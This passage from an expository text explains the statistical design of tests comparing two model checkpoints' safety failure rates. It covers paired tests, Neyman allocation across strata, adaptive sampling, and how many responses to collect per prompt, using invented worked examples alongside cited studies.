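The estimated difference is (x − y)/m. If there is no true difference, b equals c and the variance formula for a single score reduces to b + c. McNemar's statistic divides the squared estimate by the estimate's variance in that case, (b + c)/m, using (x + y)/m to estimate b + c. Pairs on which the checkpoints agree don't help show which one is worse, but they count toward m, so the developer needs them to estimate how large the difference is.

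Neyman allocation complicates the test because it samples some strata much more heavily than others. With 891, 639 and 470 pairs, the expected counts are about 126 prompts that only B fails and 38 that only A fails. Dividing the gap between these counts by 2,000 gives a difference of 4.4 points instead of the true 2.7, for the same reason that raw pooled failure rates were wrong earlier. McNemar's test on these pooled counts would test whether the checkpoints differ on the sampled mixture of prompts, which can be true when D is zero or false when it isn't. The developer should instead divide the weighted estimate of D by its standard error.

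### How small a difference the test can detect

Kotawala turns the paired variance into a required sample size. For an unstratified test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, the number of pairs needed is approximately

N* = (2.80 × T / δ)²

where T is the standard deviation of the paired score over the whole population. The figure of 2.80 is 1.96 + 0.84, the usual normal values for a two-sided 5% test and for 80% power. To find the smallest difference that a given design can reliably detect, multiply its standard error by 2.80. The standard error depends slightly on the size of the difference, so this is an approximation.

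With 4,000 responses, the smallest detectable difference in the example is about 2.4 points for unstratified separate prompts, 1.8 for Neyman allocation of separate prompts, 1.4 for unstratified pairs and 1.2 for Neyman allocation of pairs. All four designs have at least an 80% chance of detecting the true difference of 2.7 points. If B were only 1.5 points worse than A, only the two paired designs would have at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

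Kotawala proposes dividing the number of prompts tested by N*, calculated from the observed difference, and reporting the ratio. A ratio below 1 means that the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size with 80% power, not that the two models are equally good. The ratio was below 1 for 11 of 40 model comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and for 4 of the 9 comparisons between adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions.

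A statistically significant result can still fall well short of this standard. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, Llama-3-8B and gemma-7B differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. One version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gave 0.054. Kotawala's ratio was only about one half.

For the 40 leaderboard comparisons, the standard formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired formula, and the factor was between 1.60 and 2.75 for half of the comparisons. The factors for the three strata in the invented example are 2.1, 2.5 and 2.6, so its overlap between failures is fairly typical of these comparisons. However, the leaderboard benchmarks measure accuracy, and safety failures are often much rarer than wrong answers.

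Kotawala also warns about an easy mistake in planning a paired test. Many sample-size calculators cover only separate samples, so a user may multiply the calculator's answer by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. This gives about half the correct number for three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked, because they report the size of one group and the correction assumes the variance of both. For models that are right 65% and 60% of the time with a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 prompts, but the test needs 1,028.

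### Choosing individual test items

Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, studied how to compare an existing model with a challenger, such as two spam filters, when unlabeled items are plentiful and only labels cost money. They found that the best probability of choosing an item x is proportional to

p(x) × √E[(d(x) − D)²]

Here p(x) is the item's share of the population, d(x) is the difference between the two models' errors on it, and D is the overall difference. The expectation averages over the possible values of the item's true label, which is still unknown.

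This is close to Neyman allocation with one item per stratum, except that it measures the spread around the overall D instead of around each stratum's own average. Sawade and colleagues also draw items at random from the whole pool, so the number from each part of the pool varies by chance, which adds some variance that a stratified sample avoids.

They also proved that, in large samples, the sampling scheme with the lowest variance has the highest chance of detecting a true difference. So in an ordinary test of whether two models differ at all, the choice of items that minimizes the variance also maximizes the power of the test.

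When two classifiers give the same answer, either both are right or both are wrong, so the item contributes nothing to the difference whatever its label. The method therefore uses most of its labels on items where the classifiers disagree. In experiments on spam filtering and on two tasks with numerical predictions, it reduced labeling effort by 70% to 90% compared with random sampling. A simpler version for classifiers, which samples at random from the disagreements, did almost as well.

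A developer testing chatbots can't expect savings on that scale. A spam filter's answers take little compute, and comparing them shows where two filters disagree. Two checkpoints almost never write the same text, so finding out whether exactly one of them broke a safety rule requires judging both responses, which the method is supposed to avoid. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) excludes judged outcomes from a sequential method based on disagreements. For safety tests, the practical substitute is to predict which categories will have many discordant pairs and sample those more heavily.

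### Evidence from language models

No published study appears to have used Neyman allocation to estimate the difference in safety failure rates between two checkpoints. Liu and colleagues mention safety monitoring and testing successive releases as reasons to evaluate models with fewer labels, but their experiments evaluate one model at a time and include no safety tests.

Evaluators already use paired analysis. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes inspect_evals, a collection of more than 70 tests created with the UK AI Security Institute. The maintainers compare models using both paired and unpaired standard errors, and note that the paired ones are typically smaller. They list stratified sampling only as a future improvement, for checking new tests without running them in full.

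*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) is the nearest study. They score each prompt 1 if only the new version of a model answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The variance is the same as in the paired formula above, with correct answers in place of failures. A judge model predicts the probabilities of the three scores for every prompt, and their version of Neyman allocation samples prompts in proportion to the resulting standard deviation. They tested it on real updates, including Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, and it did poorly when judged by how many labels a sequential test needed to reach a decision. That goal is different from a small standard error at a fixed budget.

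Two other studies suggest that the gains from better allocation can be small when the aim is to pick the better of two models. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) compared a fixed testing design with optimized ones on ten pairs of models. At the middle of its three budgets, the fixed design led to the correct decision 97.9% of the time, compared with 98.4% for an optimized design with four strata. At the largest budget, both were right more than 99% of the time. These results left little room for improvement. A more precise estimate also often leads to the same choice, so the share of correct decisions can hide a real gain in precision.

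*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) studies which of two models' answers people prefer. It compares proportional allocation with a two-stage method that first screens the types of prompt and then concentrates on those with the clearest differences. On data from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, the two-stage method gave no benefit, because the differences were spread thinly over many prompts and each question typically appeared only once per pair of models. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of test questions, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference across 15 pairs of models, but only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

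## When the variances are not known in advance

To divide 2,000 pairs among the strata by Neyman allocation, the developer needs T_h, the standard deviation of the paired score in each stratum. The developer does not know T_h in advance because it depends on how often the checkpoints disagree in that stratum, which is close to what the test is meant to measure. Rough values are good enough, since the loss from a wrong allocation grows only with the square of the errors. But some ways of guessing T_h fail badly, mostly where safety failures are rare.

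### A pilot with no discordant pairs

The variances can be estimated from a pilot, a small first sample, but a pilot can miss rare discordant pairs. Suppose the developer tests 50 pairs in each stratum, estimates every T_h, and uses the formula to allocate the remaining 1,850 pairs. On plainly harmful requests only 1.4% of pairs are discordant, so the chance that 50 pairs include none is 0.986^50, or 49%. If none are discordant, the estimated T_h is zero and the formula gives that stratum no more pairs, although it makes up 70% of the population.

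A design that always took 50 plainly harmful pairs would have a standard error of about 1.19 percentage points, compared with 0.414 for the best allocation. The developer would not see this in the results if none of the 50 pairs were discordant, because the stratum's estimated difference and variance would both be zero. In that case, D̂ averages 2.0 points instead of 2.7, with a calculated standard error of 0.23 points. A 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) would then miss the true difference about 85% of the time.

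A larger pilot is more likely to include at least one discordant pair from this stratum, but the chance rises slowly, reaching 95% at 213 pairs. If only one pair in a thousand were discordant, reaching 95% would take about 3,000 pairs, which is more than the whole budget.

Smoothing is much more efficient. Before calculating T_h, the developer adds half a discordant pair and half a concordant pair to the pilot's counts. Zero discordant pairs out of 50 becomes 0.5 out of 51, or about 1%, which gives a T_h of 0.10, close to the true 0.118. If the estimates for the other two strata are right, the plainly harmful stratum now gets 806 pairs and the variance is less than 1% above the minimum. The correction has little effect once there are 20 or 30 discordant pairs.

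Smoothing can assign too many pairs to a stratum where the checkpoints really almost always agree. If only one plainly harmful pair in 10,000 were discordant, the true T_h would be 0.01 and the smoothed value would be ten times too high. The variance would then be 48% above the minimum, but the minimum would be lower, and the standard error would be only 0.30 points.

The developer can also set a minimum sample size for each stratum. A flat minimum of 200 pairs is not enough here, because a pilot with no discordant pairs would still leave the variance at 2.3 times its lowest achievable value. Guaranteeing each stratum half of its proportional share, which is 700, 200 and 100 pairs, works better. The same pilot then raises the variance by only 4%. Whatever the true values of T_h, the variance also can't exceed twice that of proportional allocation, because halving a stratum's sample doubles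 its contribution to the variance.

A pilot can use much of the sample when there are many strata. With 16 policy areas, a pilot of 50 pairs in each would use 800 of the 2,000 pairs. Pilot pairs still count toward the final estimate, so they are wasted only in strata where the Neyman allocation is below 50.

### When a pilot does more harm than good

*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2024) compares an equal split of people between treatment and control groups with a Neyman split based on a pilot. If the two groups have similar standard deviations, an equal split is close to optimal, and noise in the pilot mostly moves the allocation away from that optimum.

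With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, the equal split had the lower variance whenever the ratio of the standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. A pilot of 50 narrowed that range to between 0.81 and 1.23. For a more skewed distribution, the ranges were much wider: 0.49 to 2.22 with a pilot of 20 and 0.64 to 1.61 with a pilot of 50.

The difference comes from kurtosis, which measures how much of the variance is due to rare extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A yes/no outcome with rate p has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is about 98 at a failure rate of 1%. When failures are rare, the variance of a failure label is therefore as hard to estimate as that of a heavy-tailed quantity, even though the label can only be 0 or 1.

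One of Cai and Rafi's examples is a savings experiment in the Philippines. After 12 months, changes in savings had a standard deviation about three times as large among people offered a new account as among people who received only marketing. A difference that large would favor Neyman allocation if it were known in advance. But a few people had enormous changes in their balances, and the pilot would have needed about 475 people, over a quarter of the experiment, before the Neyman split beat an equal one.

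Typical losses are smaller than this suggests. When the groups had equal standard deviations, a 20-person pilot raised the mean squared error by 2.9% for normal outcomes and by 17% to 26% for heavier-tailed ones. A 50-person pilot raised it by 1.5% to 13%. Cai and Rafi also proved that the possible loss has no upper limit, while the best possible gain is to halve the variance.

This is a good reason to skip a pilot when splitting responses between checkpoints A and B, where even a perfect split would reduce the variance by only 1%. Allocating responses across strata can reduce the variance more. For this kind of problem, where the goal is to estimate the averages of several groups, Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026) show in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* that a simple two-stage design can beat equal sample sizes even in modest samples, provided that the variances differ and the pilot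 is informative enough.

Cai and Rafi tried several ways to make the Neyman split more cautious, and the most promising was to raise the ratio of estimated standard deviations to a power τ between 0 and 1. The equivalent for strata is to make each sample size proportional to W_h T_h^τ, which gives Neyman allocation at τ = 1 and proportional allocation at τ = 0. With τ = 0.5 and the true T_h, the strata in the example get 1,158, 524 and 318 pairs, and the variance is 8% above the minimum. The half-pair correction is still needed, because an estimated T_h of zero stays zero when raised to any positive power.

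### Updating the allocation during the test

The developer can revise the allocation as results come in instead of relying on one pilot. The simplest method always takes the next observation from the stratum where it would reduce the estimated variance most. But a stratum with no failures so far has an estimated variance of zero, so this method never samples from it again.

*TS-Neyman*, a June 2026 paper by three statisticians at Iowa State University, adds randomness to avoid this trap. The algorithm works as follows:

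1. Take at least two observations from each stratum.
2. For each stratum, combine the results so far with a weak prior guess to get a probability distribution over its possible variances.
3. Draw one variance at random from each distribution.
4. Calculate how much one more observation would reduce the overall variance if the drawn values were correct, using the formula from Kadane's method.
5. Sample from the stratum with the largest reduction, update its distribution, and repeat from step 3.

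When a stratum has few observations, the distribution for its variance is wide, so the algorithm sometimes draws a large variance for it and gives it another observation. Like the half pair, the prior guess keeps the distribution away from zero when every result so far is identical. As observations accumulate, the distributions narrow, and the algorithm ends up close to Kadane's method for known variances.

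The paper tested the algorithm on an artificial population with yes/no errors. Error rates ranged from 2% in the largest stratum, which held half the population, to 35% in the smallest. Compared with Neyman allocation using the true standard deviations, the algorithm's mean squared error was at most 14% higher, and equal allocation's was 36% to 49% higher. The method that always follows the current estimates had 5 to 79 times the error, and a two-stage pilot had 4 to 38 times the error.

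A second test estimated how often a text classifier misclassified comments from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. The strata were five equal groups ordered by the classifier's confidence, with error rates from 31.2% in the least confident group to 2.1% in the most confident. The table shows the mean squared error relative to Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations.

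| Labels | Equal | Two-stage pilot | Always following current estimates | TS-Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 1.08 | 3.29 | 6.21 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 8.35 | 17.22 | 1.05 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.73 | 33.60 | 1.08 |

The value of 0.90 is presumably simulation noise. For the two methods that rely on their early estimates, the relative error grows with the budget because a neglected stratum keeps only its few early labels while the error of the ideal allocation keeps falling. With a budget of 2,000 labels, the method that follows its current estimates put 1,506 in the least confident group, compared with 703 under the ideal allocation and 695 under TS-Neyman.

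The five groups are the same size, so proportional allocation is the same as equal allocation here, and it lost at most 21%. A badly designed adaptive method could lose far more. Its failures depend on both tiny first samples and rare errors. In a separate test with normally distributed outcomes, five initial observations per stratum were enough for the deterministic method to match the ideal allocation.

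### Designs for splitting a budget between two groups

Zhao's method assigns subjects to two groups in several stages, each much larger than the last. With M stages and N subjects in total, the cumulative sample after stage m should be roughly N^(m/M), multiplied by a tuning constant. Leaving out the constant, a two-stage test with 4,000 responses would collect about 63 in the first stage. A three-stage test would have about 16 after the first stage and 252 after the second. In practice the constants can be large. In Zhao's two-stage simulations with 1,000 subjects, the first stage had about 316, roughly ten times the number without the constant.

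Those simulations used the advertising data mentioned earlier, in which one strategy had twice the standard deviation of the other. The adaptive designs lowered the variance by about 10% compared with an equal split, nearly the full reduction possible if the variances had been known in advance. Designs with two or three stages did about as well as those with five.

This method is poorly suited to rare failures. If one group shows almost no variation in the first stage, the rule assigns every remaining subject to the other group, so a checkpoint that happened not to fail early on would get no more prompts. Zhao proves a bound on the average loss only for outcomes that are not too large relative to their standard deviation. At a failure rate of 1%, the conditions of the two-stage proof hold only with about 140 million subjects or more, though Zhao recommends at least several hundred in practice.

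Clip-OGD, an algorithm by Dai and colleagues, adjusts the allocation after every result instead of working in separate stages. It assigns each new subject at random, starting with a probability of one half for each group, and uses the squared outcomes so far to shift the probability toward the group that needs more observations. Limits on the probability start at exactly one half and widen slowly. With the recommended settings and 4,000 subjects, each group still has at least a 14% chance of receiving the last subject, so the algorithm never stops sampling either group.

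This caution slows the algorithm down. In simulations based on a field experiment with small businesses in Egypt, Clip-OGD needed about 4,000 subjects, the entire budget in our example, to match an equal split. On the binary test described above, a version adapted for several strata had a mean squared error 17% to 32% higher than the ideal allocation's.

One benefit of the algorithm is that it protects against subjects arriving in an unfavorable order. When Dai and colleagues swapped the two possible outcomes of the first 100 subjects, a two-stage design did worse than an equal split even in large samples, because its pilot was unrepresentative. A developer can avoid this by shuffling the prompts before the test. *Sigmoid-FTRL* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows that if subjects can arrive in any order, the gap to the best possible variance shrinks no faster than 1/√N in the worst case.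 Earlier work achieved a faster rate, log(N)/N, for subjects drawn at random, which suggests how much shuffling can help.

### Bias and confidence intervals

The stratified estimate is unbiased when the developer fixes the sample sizes in advance, but it can become biased when they depend on the results. In the pilot with no smoothing, a stratum with no discordant pairs gets no further samples, so its estimate stays at zero. A stratum with a few too many discordant pairs does get more samples, which mostly correct its estimate. D̂ therefore averages about 2.4 points over all possible pilots instead of 2.7. With the half-pair correction, sampling continues in both cases and the bias drops below 0.01 points.

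To remove the bias completely, the developer can use the pilot only for planning and estimate D from the later pairs. Discarding the 150 pilot pairs out of 2,000 raises the variance by about 8%. Clip-OGD uses all the data and weights each result by the inverse of the probability its assignment had when it was made. This estimate is exactly unbiased as long as no probability reaches zero.

*TS-Neyman* uses the ordinary stratified estimate, which is not exactly unbiased in small samples. The paper proves that the estimate converges to the true value and that its errors approach a normal distribution with the same variance as under the ideal allocation. Ordinary confidence intervals are therefore valid in large samples. The proof assumes that every stratum has some variation and that each result is known before the next draw. A developer who generates responses in large batches would not meet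 the second condition.

Confidence intervals need more care under other adaptive designs. Zhao warns that intervals from the multi-stage design may contain the true value less often than they should. Dai and colleagues proved that 95% intervals for Clip-OGD are valid if they extend 4.47 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96, but the extra width would cancel any realistic gain in precision. Their simulations suggested that the usual width is enough, and Chen and colleagues have since proved this for a successor to Clip-OGD.

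These proofs apply to large samples and do not help with a stratum that has produced no discordant pairs. Zero discordant pairs out of 50 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 5.8%. In a stratum with a weight of 0.70, a rate that high could change D by as much as 4.1 points, which is more than the difference in the example. The developer should therefore use the smoothed variance in the standard error as well as in the allocation.

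### Variances from a smaller model

Answers from a smaller, cheaper model can sometimes help predict where the results will vary. In the experiments described earlier, Liu and colleagues estimated each stratum's standard deviation from how consistently such a model answered the questions. They put the questions on which all ten of its answers agreed into one stratum and divided the rest into four strata of equal size.

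One experiment used a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters to guide the testing of a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a set of academic multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average mean squared error over five budgets, relative to simple random sampling.

| Allocation | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Based on the smaller model | 83.7% |
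| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

Perfect knowledge of the variances would have lowered the error by only about 9% compared with proportional allocation, and the smaller model provided nearly all of that reduction.

The method is robust because it adds 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation, which keeps it close to proportional allocation, with sampling rates within a factor of 1.67 of each other. Offsets between 0.5 and 1 did almost equally well, while an offset of 5 lost about half of the gain over proportional allocation. In our example, where T_h varies more, an offset of 0.75 would be too large. Even with the true values of T_h, the variance would be 20% above the minimum, compared with 35% for proportional allocation.

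Liu and colleagues also tried choosing individual questions according to the smaller model's uncertainty, but this did not beat random sampling. A question that was easy for the smaller model and hard for the larger one was unlikely to be chosen, so it got a huge weight when it was chosen. In a stratified sample, all questions in the same stratum have the same weight.

It is unclear how well this would work for comparing checkpoints, because agreement among a small model's answers reflects that model's uncertainty, while T_h depends on how often A and B differ. Liu and colleagues also expect open-ended responses, which most safety tests collect, to be harder because grading errors can hide the gain in precision.

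### The old checkpoint as a guide

The developer usually has a better source in checkpoint A's results from earlier tests. In the worked example, dividing the 2,000 pairs according to A's standard deviations raised the variance by only 1.4%. The developer doesn't need a pilot, and the estimate stays unbiased because the sample sizes are fixed before B answers anything.

Allocating pairs based on A's record fails if B gets worse at something A almost never got wrong. Suppose A fails on 0.01% of plainly harmful requests instead of 1%, and a change in training raises B's failure rate there to 3%. Assume also that B fails wherever A does and that the other two strata are unchanged. The true difference is now 4.1 points, about half of it from plainly harmful requests. But the variance estimated from A's record is close to zero in that stratum, so it gets only 121 of the 2,000 pairs. The variance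 of the estimated difference is then five times the minimum, and the standard error is 1.11 points instead of 0.50. If A had never failed on plainly harmful requests, that stratum would get no pairs and the test would miss the regression.

A simple fix is to plan for the regression the developer would want to notice. If the developer treats A's failure rate as at least 1% in every stratum, plainly harmful requests get 782 pairs. The table shows how far each allocation's variance is above the minimum in the two cases.

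| Allocation of pairs | Original example | Hidden regression |
|---|---|---|
| A's standard deviations | 1.4% | 401% |
| A's standard deviations, assuming a failure rate of at least 1% | 1.4% | 9% |
| Equal | 6.7% | 19% |
| Proportional | 35% | 15% |

The assumed rate of 1% is only a third of B's true rate in the second case, but it is close enough. For a developer who wants to catch smaller regressions in a stratum, guaranteeing that stratum a reasonable number of prompts matters more than guessing the rate more accurately.

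### Allocation without any variance information

Proportional allocation uses only the weights, which the developer has to choose anyway. If the developer knows only that no stratum's standard deviation exceeds some limit S, the worst case is that all of them equal S. The variance is then S² Σ W_h²/n_h, and proportional allocation minimizes it because it is the same as Neyman allocation when the standard deviations are equal.

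*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a large error without requiring the variances to be known. The limit depends on the sample sizes only through Σ W_h²/n_h, so proportional allocation gives the strongest guarantee. The guarantee is very loose, though. For 2,000 pairs, it puts the error below 6.1 points with 95% confidence, while the usual calculation for proportional allocation in the example gives 0.9 points.

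Equal allocation also needs no variance information, and it does better than proportional allocation in the original example. With three strata, its variance is at most three times the minimum, whereas the variance under proportional allocation could reach ten times the minimum if all the variation were in copyright requests, which have a weight of 0.10. But the minimum would be small in that case. For a developer who cares about the size of the error rather than its ratio to the minimum, undersampling a large stratum is a greater risk than undersampling a small one.

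Equal allocation spends too much of the labeling budget on tiny strata. Choi and colleagues estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 200 labeled answers, stratified by the model's stated confidence. Some strata were very small, and equal allocation had a typical error of 4.56 points, compared with 2.46 for proportional allocation and 2.41 for Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations.

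## When the draws are not independent

The variance formulas so far treat every label as an independent random draw from its stratum. They hold if the developer draws each prompt at random and each checkpoint answers it once. But a developer may collect several responses to one prompt, or test ten rewordings of one request. Those labels tend to agree, so a hundred of them carry less information than a hundred independent ones.

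### Variation between prompts and between responses

A language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same checkpoint can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Let p_A(x) be the probability that checkpoint A fails on prompt x. If A's failure rate on copyright requests is 40%, p_A(x) might be 1 on 40% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, or it might be 0.4 on every prompt. With one response per prompt, the variance of each result is 0.24 in both cases. A second response to the same prompt adds no information in the first case, but adds as much as a response to a new prompt in the second.

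Real tests differ in this respect too. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question when the questions were about small tables than when they were about logical fallacies, but the fallacy questions differed less from one another.

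In a paired comparison, the two sources of variance in stratum h are:

t_h² = variance across prompts of p_B(x) − p_A(x)

w_h² = average across prompts of p_A(x)(1 − p_A(x)) + p_B(x)(1 − p_B(x))

They add up to T_h², the variance of the paired score, so the earlier formulas for pairs already include both. If each checkpoint gives K responses to each of m_h prompts, the variance of the stratum's estimated difference is

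(t_h² + w_h²/K) / m_h

Repeated responses shrink only the w_h² part, while new prompts shrink both.

Two responses per prompt are enough to estimate w_h² and t_h² separately. To estimate A's part of w_h², the developer halves the share of prompts on which A's two labels disagree. The same calculation for B gives the rest. To estimate t_h², the developer averages the K scores on each prompt, takes the variance of these averages across prompts, and subtracts w_h²/K. Without the subtraction, the estimate would count random variation between responses as variation between prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that skipping a correction of this kind left errors of about 70% in the estimated between-prompt variance, even with 2,000 data points and five answers per question.

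### Measurements on capability tests

Wang measured both components for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error due to randomness in the answers. The variance due to the choice of questions, t², was therefore typically less than a fifth of the total variance.

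Related checkpoints had an even smaller t². Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The question part of the standard error was about a sixth of the answer part, which puts t² at about 3% of the variance. We would expect this if the same tasks are hard for both runs. If B were an exact copy of A, t² would be zero, even though the two would still disagree on many prompts.

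When w² dominates, averaging repeated answers helps a lot. By Wang's calculation, 36 answers per task would cut the standard error on the software tasks to about 0.24 times the answer part. But 36 times as many tasks with one answer each would cut it to about 0.17 times the answer part, if that many tasks existed.

The balance also depends on temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the answers contributed more variance than the questions at a temperature of 0.8 and less at 0.2, but the total variance was about the same.

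Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor way to make a test more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of true/false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so the variance between answers to the same question disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays at 1/4, and repeating questions can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% in another of Miller's examples. A developer who wants to measure the failure rate users will experience should test at the temperature users get.

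All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the ratios may not carry over to safety. If both checkpoints refuse most harmful prompts every time, those prompts add almost nothing to w², and the balance depends on the few where refusal is uncertain.

### How often refusals change

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested 876 harmful prompts on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random word choices). A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had responses that did not all get the same label.

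These figures overstate the variation in an ordinary safety test, which uses one temperature and a yes/no label. With only the seed varying, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, and between 13% and 24% at temperature 1. Across all 20 settings, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label over the four models when there were three labels. With two labels, the average fell to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as a failure and 11.4% if it counted as safe. Some of the changes came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical text.

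The changes were concentrated in certain categories. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By that measure, 89% of 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with none of 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen assigned the categories by searching for keywords, and does not say which model or judge these figures describe. The self-harm group is also so small that its true share of unstable prompts could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Even so, the gap suggests that w² can differ greatly between strata.

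Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, because a single response from one of the models matched the majority label of all 20 responses only 92.5% of the time. Repeated responses help in deciding whether a particular prompt is safe, but they matter less for estimating a failure rate, because single responses to randomly chosen prompts already give an unbiased average. A majority vote would bias the estimate, since a prompt that fails 30% of the time would usually count as safe. A developer who collects several responses per prompt should average their labels instead.

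### How many responses to draw per prompt

If new prompts are free and only responses cost money, one response per prompt is best. For a fixed number of responses, drawing several per prompt means averaging over fewer prompts, which increases the contribution of the between-prompt variance t² and leaves that of the within-prompt variance w² unchanged. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses the same reasoning to derive this result for a different quantity.

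New prompts often do cost something, because somebody has to write them, check them and sort them into strata. Let c0 be the cost of a new prompt and c1 the cost of generating and judging one response. A prompt that each checkpoint answers K times then costs c0 + 2Kc1. For a given budget, the variance is proportional to the cost per prompt times the variance per prompt:

(c0 + 2Kc1)(t² + w²/K) = c0t² + 2c1w² + 2Kc1t² + c0w²/K

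Only the last two terms depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

K = √(w²c0 / (2c1t²))

K can't be less than 1, so the developer uses one response whenever the formula gives a smaller number. For whole-number K, going from K to K + 1 responses is worthwhile as long as K(K + 1) is less than w²c0/(2c1t²).

Medical researchers use the same rule to decide how many measurements to take from each patient. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives an example where each patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per patient. The study would cost 8,400 units with four measurements per patient, 8,640 with three and 12,180 with one, so the exact number matters little near the optimum.

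Repeats are not always worthwhile. *Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment* finds that one measurement from as many people as possible is generally best when people differ a lot. Several measurements per person can be better when people are expensive to recruit and differ little. Two similar checkpoints tested on expert-written prompts may fit the second case. If the prompts come from a log of user traffic, c0 is close to zero and K should be 1.

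### Prompts and responses across strata

The split between t² and w² can change the allocation across strata. Suppose a new prompt in the running example costs as much as eight responses, so c0 = 8 and c1 = 1. The formula then simplifies to K = 2w/t. The variances in the table below are invented, but they add up to the T_h² used so far. The copyright stratum has the largest share of response variance, in line with Larsen's results.

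| Stratum | t² | w² | Responses per checkpoint (K) | Prompts | Response pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 0.00695 | 0.00695 | 2 | 834 | 1,668 |
| Ambiguous | 0.0175 | 0.070 | 4 | 378 | 1,512 |
| Copyright | 0.019 | 0.171 | 6 | 197 | 1,182 |
| Total | | | | 1,409 | 4,362 |

This design uses about 20,000 units, the same as 2,000 prompts with one response from each checkpoint, but lowers the standard error from 0.414 to 0.350 percentage points. Halving or doubling K in any one stratum would raise that stratum's variance by 11% to 13% with the same number of units, so rough estimates of t² and w² are good enough.

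To find the number of prompts, treat a prompt with all its responses as one observation and apply the version of Neyman's rule for unequal costs. Substituting the best K gives a simple result, provided K is above 1 in every stratum:

number of prompts ∝ W_h t_h

number of responses ∝ W_h w_h

In the copyright stratum, B's failure rate exceeds A's by a similar amount from prompt to prompt, but whether any one response fails is hard to predict. The stratum's share of the prompts therefore falls from 24% to 14%, although it gets 27% of the responses.

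Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, derive the same pattern for trials that assign whole groups, such as schools, to treatment or control. The number of schools in each arm should be proportional to the standard deviation between schools, and the number of students to the standard deviation within schools.

Sometimes no new prompts are available. If only 300 copyright prompts exist, the invented figures give a lower variance for two responses per checkpoint to each prompt than 470 different prompts with one response each would give. Further repeats help less and less because they do not reduce t²/300. In an example from Miller, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten, and it cannot fall below 6.6 points however many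 answers are collected.

### A fixed benchmark or a sample from a wider population

Whether t² belongs in the standard error depends on what the developer wants to know. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. If the test set is a sample from that universe, another sample would have given a different result, so the standard error should include t². If the developer cares only about the prompts in the set and tests all of them, the choice of prompts adds no error, and only w² remains.

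If both checkpoints answer each of the 2,000 prompts in the original Neyman allocation once, the standard error is 0.414 points when the prompts represent all future requests and 0.344 points when they are the only prompts of interest. NIST warns that the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for a fixed benchmark, and that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. Developers usually want to know how a checkpoint will handle requests it has not yet received, so the larger standard error is normally right. The smaller one fits a narrower question, such as whether B fails more often on a regulator's published list of prompts.

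On a fixed benchmark, every prompt can be its own stratum. With M equally weighted prompts, the variance of the estimated difference is

V = (1/M²) Σ [p_A(x)(1 − p_A(x))/K_A(x) + p_B(x)(1 − p_B(x))/K_B(x)]

where K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the numbers of responses to prompt x. By Neyman's rule, each number should be proportional to the standard deviation of that checkpoint's label on that prompt. The two checkpoints don't need equal numbers, because their responses to a given prompt are independent of each other.

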